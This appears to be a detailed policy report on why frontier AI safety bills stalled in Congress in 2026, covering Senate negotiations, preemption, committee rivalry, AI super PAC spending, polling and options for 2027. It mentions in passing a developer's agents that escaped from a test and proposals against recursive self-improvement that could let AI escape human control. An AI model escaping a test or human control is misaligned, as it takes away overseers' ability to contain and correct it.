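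Thune said the same day that he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the right approach, but wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, said he saw no proposal close to a vote and pointed to the short time left and the party's other priorities. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown three days earlier.

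By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said this frustrated him.

The negotiators never published the text, so outsiders can't tell which clause they failed to agree on. The courts' role, the list of risks and the treatment of state law were still unsettled in mid-September, and any one of them could have prevented an agreement.

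### Warner's request for unanimous consent

A senator who can't get a committee to act can ask the whole Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. This is tempting because it takes minutes, while opponents can make the normal route take about a week. Once supporters file a motion to end debate, the Senate waits two days to vote on it and may then debate for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can force the Senate to go through this twice, once to take up the bill and again to pass it.

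John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try to advance a bill on September 16 that would require AI companies to have a kill switch, controlled by the companies rather than the government. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought his bill was the only one that could pass soon. He called a larger AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

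Warner made his own request on September 29, the day the Senate talks publicly stalled and Trump signed the accord with six companies. He considered the administration's oversight haphazard, and his bill's AI Safety Board would have replaced it with a fixed procedure. Cruz's objection ended the attempt.

Cruz had at least two likely reasons. He wanted to move his own bill with Klobuchar through his committee, and passing Warner's by consent would have skipped the markup. He also prefers lighter regulation than a board that could delay every frontier model by weeks. In 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask for waivers from federal rules, and he rewrote the moratorium on state AI laws to try to save it.

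A single senator can block unanimous consent, so the objection is weak evidence of how many others supported Warner. Senators often make these requests expecting an objection, because it puts an opponent on the record.

### The lame-duck session

The election removed the immediate deadline, and members drafted new legislation, including the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act. Neither these nor the bill Cruz hoped to mark up had become law by early December.

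Congress has less time to pass a bill than the calendar suggests, because Trump could block a late one by not signing it. If he neither signs nor vetoes a bill, it normally becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays. But if Congress has adjourned and so prevented him from returning the bill, it dies, and Congress can't override him. This is called a pocket veto. The current Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, so a bill that reached Trump after December 22 could die without his having to explain why. To avoid that risk, both chambers would have had to agree on identical text in less than three weeks, starting from drafts that hadn't been through committee.

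Democrats also have less reason to hurry than they did in September. A Democrat who accepted broad preemption in December to win Cruz's support would be conceding more than the party might need to in January, when Cruz will no longer run the committee. Cruz has reason to reach a deal before then. These opposing incentives would make a deal harder even if the parties' aims were close.

### Did Trump's opposition stop the bills?

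Trump publicly opposed new rules. The week Thune and Cruz were trying to finish their bill, he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Roll Call reported. Johnson also favored self-regulation, and as Speaker he could keep most bills off the House floor.

In the Senate, the timing is less clear. Trump published his "only control" post on September 14, but Gold had reported the disagreements on September 11, and Cantwell had complained before that. Thune and Cruz kept negotiating after the post. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, publicly rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to design the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law afterward.

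The most vocal opponents of the GAAIA draft were Democrats, unions and civil liberties groups. Trump did not cause its hostile reception. The White House had asked Congress in March for a national standard that would displace state laws, and the draft included much of what it had requested.

Trump doesn't reject every kind of government control over AI companies either. In June, Sanders proposed a fund through which the government would own half of each major AI firm, with voting shares and board seats it could use to block harmful decisions. When asked about federal stakes, Trump said he would soon discuss the idea with companies and that the public could become "a partner", Roll Call reported. He was talking about sharing profits, while Sanders also wanted control. Still, if Trump is considering part-ownership of these companies, he might accept some rules for them.

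Trump's opposition probably mattered most by making compromise less worthwhile. A Republican senator who supported a difficult bill risked a quarrel with the president over legislation he might veto. The September accord then gave hesitant Republicans a reason to wait and see whether voluntary audits worked. This is a reasonable inference from the Republicans' actions, but no bill got far enough to test whether Trump would veto it.

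### Preemption and the choice of regulator

There is strong evidence that preemption stopped GAAIA. The groups that opposed it cited preemption as their reason, similar objections had stopped the moratorium in 2025, and Public Knowledge dropped its opposition once Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their preemption clause.

But narrowing the preemption clause didn't get the FRONTIER Act through the House. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill didn't try to displace state law, yet a year after introducing it they were still writing to leaders to ask for a vote. Preemption can therefore explain why one bargain failed, but not why simpler bills failed too. It was clearly one of the disputes in the Senate talks, since Cantwell objected to a weak federal standard that overrode stronger state ones, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

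Members also disagree about which agency should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act and Warner's September bill would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Warner's July bill relied on the NSA. Sanders wants a new department. Trahan said in September that her bill would keep AI safety at Commerce, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security agencies.

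Her argument is persuasive because the NSA's work is mostly secret and the June order's tests are classified. But security agencies have many of the people who can judge whether a model is good at hacking. Commerce's CAISI could do the public work and ask those agencies for help, as it already does to some extent, so the choice looks possible to settle. The longer list of regulators mainly shows that sponsors were writing separate bills instead of combining them. The courts' role was disputed in the Senate talks, but how much that dispute helped stall a bill is unknown.

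### Would stronger backing from leaders have helped?

Obernolte and Trahan wrote the most detailed bill, but they lacked the backing of the people who decide which bills reach the House floor. Scalise deferred to Guthrie, and the Democratic commission attacked the text on the day it came out. Hawley and Blumenthal also lacked their leaders' backing. Solender reported that the two were pressing Senate leaders for a vote, which they wouldn't have needed to do with that backing.

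Unlike those bills, the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill had leadership support. The Senate majority leader was writing it with the chairman of the relevant committee, but it still failed. A leader can find time for a bill, but with 53 Republicans, Thune still needed at least seven Democrats, or more if some Republicans voted no. Leaders' support was probably necessary for most of these bills, but it wasn't enough to pass one.

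### Committee rivalry

*The New York Times* reported in late November that efforts in both parties to regulate AI were gaining momentum but that committee fights were slowing them, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal goes further and says that these fights, not policy, are blocking a law.

Rivalry between committees is a plausible cause. AI affects banks, schools, weapons and electricity, so many committees can claim part of it, and a chair who gives up a subject loses influence over it. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees. In preferring Guthrie to Obernolte, Scalise was partly saying who should be responsible for AI. Cruz may have objected to Warner partly out of rivalry too, since Warner was asking the Senate to bypass Cruz's committee.

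Disagreement over policy very likely contributed to the delay. Members disagreed in public about preemption, standards and whether Congress should act at all. Cantwell and Cruz sit on the same committee, so their dispute was not about jurisdiction. In these cases, no bill is known to have had the votes and then failed because two chairs both wanted jurisdiction over it. If the *Times* is right, rivalry slowed the work, but there is less public evidence of it than of the dispute over preemption.

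### The election calendar

In September, senators blamed a lack of time. Barrasso mentioned the tight schedule, Kennedy thought nothing large could pass before the November election, and Cruz postponed his markup until after it. Members spend much of the autumn of an election year campaigning, so a bill that isn't ready by early September has little chance of passing before the election.

Lack of time explains why nothing passed in October 2026. It doesn't explain why nothing passed in 2025, when Congress had plenty of time and its main AI proposal was the moratorium, or between Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026 and the summer recess. A deadline can also help, since negotiators often settle only when time is about to run out. The September warnings came so late that senators had only about two weeks to resolve old disagreements. If they had already agreed on preemption and the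 regulator's powers, two weeks might have been enough to hold a markup.

### What can the new majorities pass?

In January 2027 Johnson will lose control of the House floor, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, whom the Senate negotiators left out, is the Democrat in line to replace Cruz. Committees will also be able to demand documents and testimony from developers and the Commerce Department without Republican votes or Trump's consent.

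Democrats are set to hold 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who caucus with them. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported a tally of the race for majority leader that listed 16 of these senators for Schumer, 6 for Van Hollen, 3 against Schumer but without a candidate, and the other 31 as undecided or unclear.

| Step in the Senate | Votes needed if all 100 vote | Votes missing with 56 |
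|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 51 | None |
| End debate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 |

If *d* Democrats refuse to support a bill, the number of Republicans it needs to end debate is

R = 60 − (56 − d) = 4 + d

Finding four Republican senators to support the same bill may be hard because those who have worked on AI safety want different things. Hawley, Grassley and Kennedy have each sponsored an AI safety bill, and Thune and Cruz were negotiating one. All five have terms that run past 2027. But Grassley's bill protects whistleblowers, and Kennedy's leaves the kill switch with the companies, so neither has committed to government evaluators or compulsory audits.

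Preemption could gain a bill more Republican votes but lose it Democratic ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a federal ceiling on state rules attracted 12 Republicans. If the bill lost 6 of its 56 Democrats, it would have 50 + 12 = 62 votes, more than the 60 it needs. If it lost 10, it would have 46 + 12 = 58 and fail. A bill that left state laws alone might keep all 56 Democrats but fail to attract the four Republicans it would still need. The majority will have to decide which risk to take, and the quarrel over GAAIA suggests that its members will disagree.

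Van Hollen argues that the Senate's rules make it too slow to keep up with AI. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he said in November. A simple majority could end the 60-vote requirement for ordinary bills, as earlier majorities did for nominations. Democrats could then pass a bill without the votes of five of their own senators, but the president could still veto it.

Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted yes, and 290 votes in the House. If Democrats held 240 House seats, for example, they would need 50 Republicans. Five Republicans were among the members who introduced the three main bipartisan House bills (the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act).

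Unless many more Republicans change their minds, Trump would have to sign a bill or at least let it become law without his signature. He might sign one that required companies to do what they promised in the September accord, particularly if it also displaced state laws. Many Democrats would consider that too weak. They could instead send him a stronger bill and campaign against his veto in 2028. In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper called the next two years a "two-year audition" for his party (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Democrats could win over voters in that time by passing a good law, but also by backing a popular bill that never becomes law.

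### A select committee

Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). In a November 19 letter, Senator Hickenlooper asked Schumer and Van Hollen for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluators and deal with cyber and biological risks. He also suggested a Select Committee on AI with enough power and resources to help the Senate keep up.

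Others had already proposed a select committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one on September 29 because he thought Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona filed a resolution that month to create a committee that could subpoena executives and companies' financial records, Faisal reported. The committee would also study jobs, elections, children's safety and energy, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Gallego.

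A select committee could bring expert staff together and keep attention on AI between crises. Its powers would determine whether it could end the committee disputes. Hickenlooper wrote that it would "complement" the existing committees, which suggests that they would keep their authority over legislation. If so, senators would have another place to hold hearings, but Cantwell's committee would still have to approve the bill.

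The House has tried temporary committees both with and without the power to write legislation. In 2007 it created a select committee on global warming, but the chairman of Energy and Commerce resisted it, and it never got that power. In 2002 the House gave a temporary committee the job of combining other committees' recommendations into one bill to create the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill became law about five months later. An AI committee in 2027 might not have a narrow task or a president who wants the bill, as the 2002 committee did.

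A new committee also takes time to set up. Senators must agree on its size, budget and powers, and opponents can prolong debate on the founding resolution, so creating the committee might require 60 votes. Critics of delay could reasonably argue that the Commerce Committee should start marking up existing bills.

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticizes Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023, when he was majority leader. Hickok and Rotenberg, who are from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected at the time to his off-the-record meetings for senators. Schumer's efforts produced a list of priorities in 2024, but no law on frontier safety.

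The September talks were private, and the public learned about the draft from anonymous aides and lobbyists. When the talks failed, nobody outside could see what remained in dispute or suggest a way around it. Public hearings on a published text would make both easier. Senators could still do the final bargaining in private, where they can admit ignorance and try out concessions.

### Van Hollen's joint committee

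In his reply to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen proposed a joint House-Senate committee to hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation, and more power for existing committees to oversee the industry. Giella reports that Van Hollen also wants to advance existing bipartisan bills, require independent evaluation of leading developers, and prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI escape human control.

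A joint committee would get House and Senate members working on one text early, which could save time at the end. Most joint committees can only study and advise, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills directly to both chambers from 1946 to 1977. It gave Congress expertise on a technical and partly secret subject, but critics came to see it as too friendly to the nuclear industry it oversaw. Any small group that depends on a few companies for information runs the same risk.

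Van Hollen wants to counter that danger by bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own independent technical studies until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. Members could then check a developer's or an agency's claims without hiring experts in every office. But the assessment office would take time to rebuild and would do little to help a bill in early 2027.

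Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that he had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. Using the existing committees is faster if their chairs cooperate, but it leaves Schumer to settle their disputes himself. The agenda is already broad, and Van Hollen's list alone includes electricity prices, export controls, AI companies' finances and competition between online platforms. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that the party still saw the speed of AI development as a reason for Congress to act.

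### The defense bill as a vehicle

Democrats could also attach frontier rules to the annual defense authorization. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so sponsors wouldn't have to find floor time for a separate AI bill. Grassley and Coons tried this in June with their whistleblower amendment.

AI rules might also be harder for Trump to veto if they were part of the annual defense bill. He vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans voted against him to protect military pay and programs, and they might do so again if the bill included a modest AI section.

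The same feature limits what sponsors can add to the defense bill. Negotiators want it to pass, so they tend to drop anything that could endanger it, as Republican leaders did with the block on state AI laws in December 2025. Before including an unrelated provision, they also usually consult the committees responsible for its subject, which gives a chair who opposes it another chance to object. A whistleblower rule or more money for testing could survive this process, but licensing or a federal ceiling on state laws probably couldn't unless both parties' leaders had already agreed to it.

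The defense bill also tends to pass late in the year. If Democrats waited to add the FRONTIER Act to the one due in December 2027, large developers wouldn't have to publish their frameworks under federal law until December 2028, a month before Trump leaves office.

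## What part do company money and public opinion play?

Members of Congress deciding whether to support a frontier AI bill have to consider donors as well as voters. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on campaign money, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave political groups more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms. Some of these donors oppose new rules and others want them. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but very few choose a candidate based on that issue.

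### What the companies have asked for

Each of the large American developers has supported some kind of outside check on AI, and most have also worked against a particular law or bill. SB 1047, listed in the table, was a stricter California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Company | Support for oversight | Evidence on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 in 2025; wants a federal power to block unsafe models | Asked California in 2024 to narrow the state's power under SB 1047 to act before any harm occurred |
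| OpenAI | Called for a federal licensing agency in 2023; has since proposed a federal framework with outside audits | Opposed SB 1047; asked for relief from state laws in 2025 |
| Google | Demis Hassabis suggested in July 2026 that a standards body evaluate models before general release | Asked in 2025 for Congress to override state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Promised in the September accord to hire an outside auditor | Set up super PACs in 2025 to support state candidates who favor lighter AI rules |
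| Microsoft | Proposed licenses for the most capable models in 2023; lets CAISI test its models | Lobbyists acting for it and other companies pushed for the 2025 moratorium |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 and agreed with Amodei in September 2026 | Sued to block AI laws in California and Colorado |

Some of these differences are changes of mind. In 2023, Sam Altman publicly asked senators for a licensing agency. Two years later he told them, also in public, that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, toward letting the government act earlier.

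The moratorium is better evidence of a gap between public statements and lobbying. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Microsoft had earlier said that the most capable models should need a license. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating the single federal law that a company could reasonably prefer to fifty state ones.

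Liability gets less attention in the companies' public statements. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI suggested that developers that worked voluntarily with the federal government should get some protection from liability as well as from state laws. Google argued that a developer often can't see or control what its customers do with a model, and so shouldn't be responsible for their misuse. That argument is fair when a customer commits fraud, but it wouldn't apply to a developer whose own agents escaped from a test.

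Companies have to report their federal lobbying every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. The totals for 2026 won't be complete until companies file their last reports in January. The filings don't show how much was spent on AI, because each company gives one figure for all its lobbying, and Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and much else. Companies must list the bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to reveal which side they took.

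### Who paid for the campaigns?

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that draws on federal campaign filings. Brockman signed the September accord for OpenAI, but the couple's donations were personal, so they don't establish the company's position.

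*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. The cryptocurrency industry used this method in 2024, when its super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars attacking critics and helping allies in both parties. The method can work without many victories, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked may avoid the subject.

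The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its leader, Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has lobbied for changes to the Obernolte-Trahan bills. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but a nonprofit with $40 million for its other work can ask other donors to pay for campaigns. Dario Amodei separately gave the network $1 million.

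Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from teachers' unions and employees of AI companies. Gage calls these groups populist because they care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million on the elections. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Another tracker, which Stan cites, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

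Neither figure includes everything. Donors gave $180 million, far more than either figure, partly because Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left after the election. Some spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

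### New York, South Carolina and Florida

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge reported a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of what the two networks spent on all their primaries.

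Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without electing an ally. Its campaign showed other state legislators that sponsoring a safety law might make them targets too, although they could also expect help. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support.

According to Stan, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Gage found $3.2 million of this in federal filings. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Andrews's ads presented Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about his data center than about the cost of living. Voters could agree with the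 ads without having a view on catastrophic risk.

The usual sides were reversed in Florida's 25th District. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First.

Party explains these general-election results better than AI money does. Leading the Future lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, where it had backed the Republicans. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, those Republicans should have done better.

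The populist groups appear to have a better record, though the national swing toward Democrats may explain much of it. Gage counts 11 losses among the 11 candidates they targeted, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The swing is a less likely explanation for his defeat, but a single race is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

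Newsweek's own figures have a similar weakness. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published its analysis, it rated 13 as "boosters" based on their records on AI. That would be strong evidence that supporting the industry hurts candidates if few of the Republicans who won were boosters, but the article doesn't give that number.

Ads funded by AI super PACs were often about something other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to these ads weren't expressing an opinion on AI. The winners may still feel grateful to the ads' funders, but election results don't measure that.

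### What do Americans want?

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults on September 24–28 whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose too quickly, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% chose too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

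AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten respondents called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The China argument, which Trump and Johnson rely on, therefore has less public appeal than arguments for human control or worker protection.

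But respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the answers don't show what they would give up. Someone might want human control of AI and still object if a safety review delayed a useful model by ten months.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, included questions closer to the bills in Congress. It found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm. That suggests more concern about misuse than about loss of control, though a frontier law would normally cover both.

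Other polls found that majorities in both parties supported regulation. In October, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

Congress can't tell from these polls which bill to pass. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI, which sounds like support for the FRONTIER Act's IVOs. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), which sounds more like support for the SAFE AI Act. Many people would probably agree to either. The findings also don't settle whether a federal law should override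 state ones, the question that divided members most over GAAIA.

Local votes on data centers are even weaker evidence about frontier rules. On November 3, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a *Newsweek* panel that Democratic and Republican areas voted much the same way.

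People who opposed data centers cited electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, among other reasons. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI also affected their views of data centers. But a voter whose main complaint is the price of electricity gains nothing from an audit of Anthropic's safety framework. Congress could satisfy many of these voters with rules on power costs, layoffs and children's chatbots, without giving frontier developers any new safety duties.

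### How much did AI matter to voters?

Two polls about the midterms appear to contradict each other. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the *Newsweek* panel that AI ranked at the bottom of the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

The figures differ largely because the polls asked different questions. In NBC's poll, a voter could call AI, inflation, health care and corruption all major factors, but Cygnal's figure seems to count only the issue that mattered most. The NBC question also combined AI with data centers, so someone who cared only about a construction site near home could have answered yes. The NBC result therefore doesn't show that 56% of voters wanted rules on catastrophic risk.

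Results from polls before the election were consistent with Cygnal's. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll, which had voters name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, compared with 22% who named the economy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites this poll along with a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

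Campaigns still thought the subject was worth spending money on. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Hashim and colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its public advice to outside groups for almost half of its key races. That advice focused on attacking Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data center developers, though one ad in Montana featured the researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Hashim and colleagues think AI influenced voters by adding to wider concerns about corruption, job losses and electricity bills.

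The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right if AI strengthened complaints that already favored Democrats, but nobody has measured how many votes Democrats gained that way.

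### Why hasn't broad support produced a law?

The best supported explanation is that voters give AI regulation low priority. A politician gains little from pleasing people whose votes don't depend on AI policy. Suppose, using Navigator's figures, that 66% of a state's voters want more regulation and 12% want less. If 1% of the first group and 5% of the second would change their vote over it (both invented figures), a senator who supports a bill gains 0.01 × 66% = 0.66% of the electorate and loses 0.05 × 12% = 0.6%. The net gain is only 0.06% of the electorate, even though supporters of more regulation outnumber opponents by more than five to one.

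Voters who care intensely about AI can also help the safety side, even if they are a minority. Carson argues that politics is about assembling groups of voters like these, each of which may be a small part of the electorate. Gun control and abortion have influenced elections this way without being most people's top issue. AI could do the same, but the 2026 polls don't show that it has yet.

Spending by opponents of regulation probably matters less than its critics suggest, at least in elections. Safety and populist groups outspent them, and Leading the Future did badly in the competitive races it entered. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was.

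Opponents of a bill have an easier job than its supporters because they only need to stop it at one stage. A lobbyist who persuades a committee chair to wait may achieve more than $5 million of television ads would. Hashim thinks members of Congress used to fear the industry's super PACs and now have less reason to. That is plausible, but industry money isn't necessary to explain the known objections to the main bills, such as Cantwell's to a weak federal standard and the labor unions' to preemption.

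Loyalty to Trump helps explain the gap between Republican voters and Republican members of Congress. Most Republicans in Navigator's poll wanted more regulation, but a member who defies the president on AI risks a primary challenge, and few primary voters would choose a candidate for supporting AI audits. In AP-NORC's poll, only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Republicans were therefore unlikely to lose much support for following him.

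The effect of industry money is also hard to separate from loyalty to Trump. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports him, and Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's earlier spending on the incoming administration bought influence over policy. But Trump had his own reasons to resist regulation, including economic growth and competition with China, so his agreement with donors doesn't prove that they changed his mind. Neither loyalty to Trump nor industry money accounts for the Democrats who rejected GAAIA.

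*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), published after the election, argues that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, was more cautious on the *Newsweek* panel about treating opposition to data centers as a national mandate. The voters he met were angry that the world seemed to be speeding up and moving out of their control, rather than about any one thing AI had done.

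Hashim predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027, though he says Trump would still have to sign it. His colleagues are less sure that Democrats will agree on such a bill. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out that the Democrats who won are a varied group with little consensus on AI, and they expect the pressure to deliver results to divide them.
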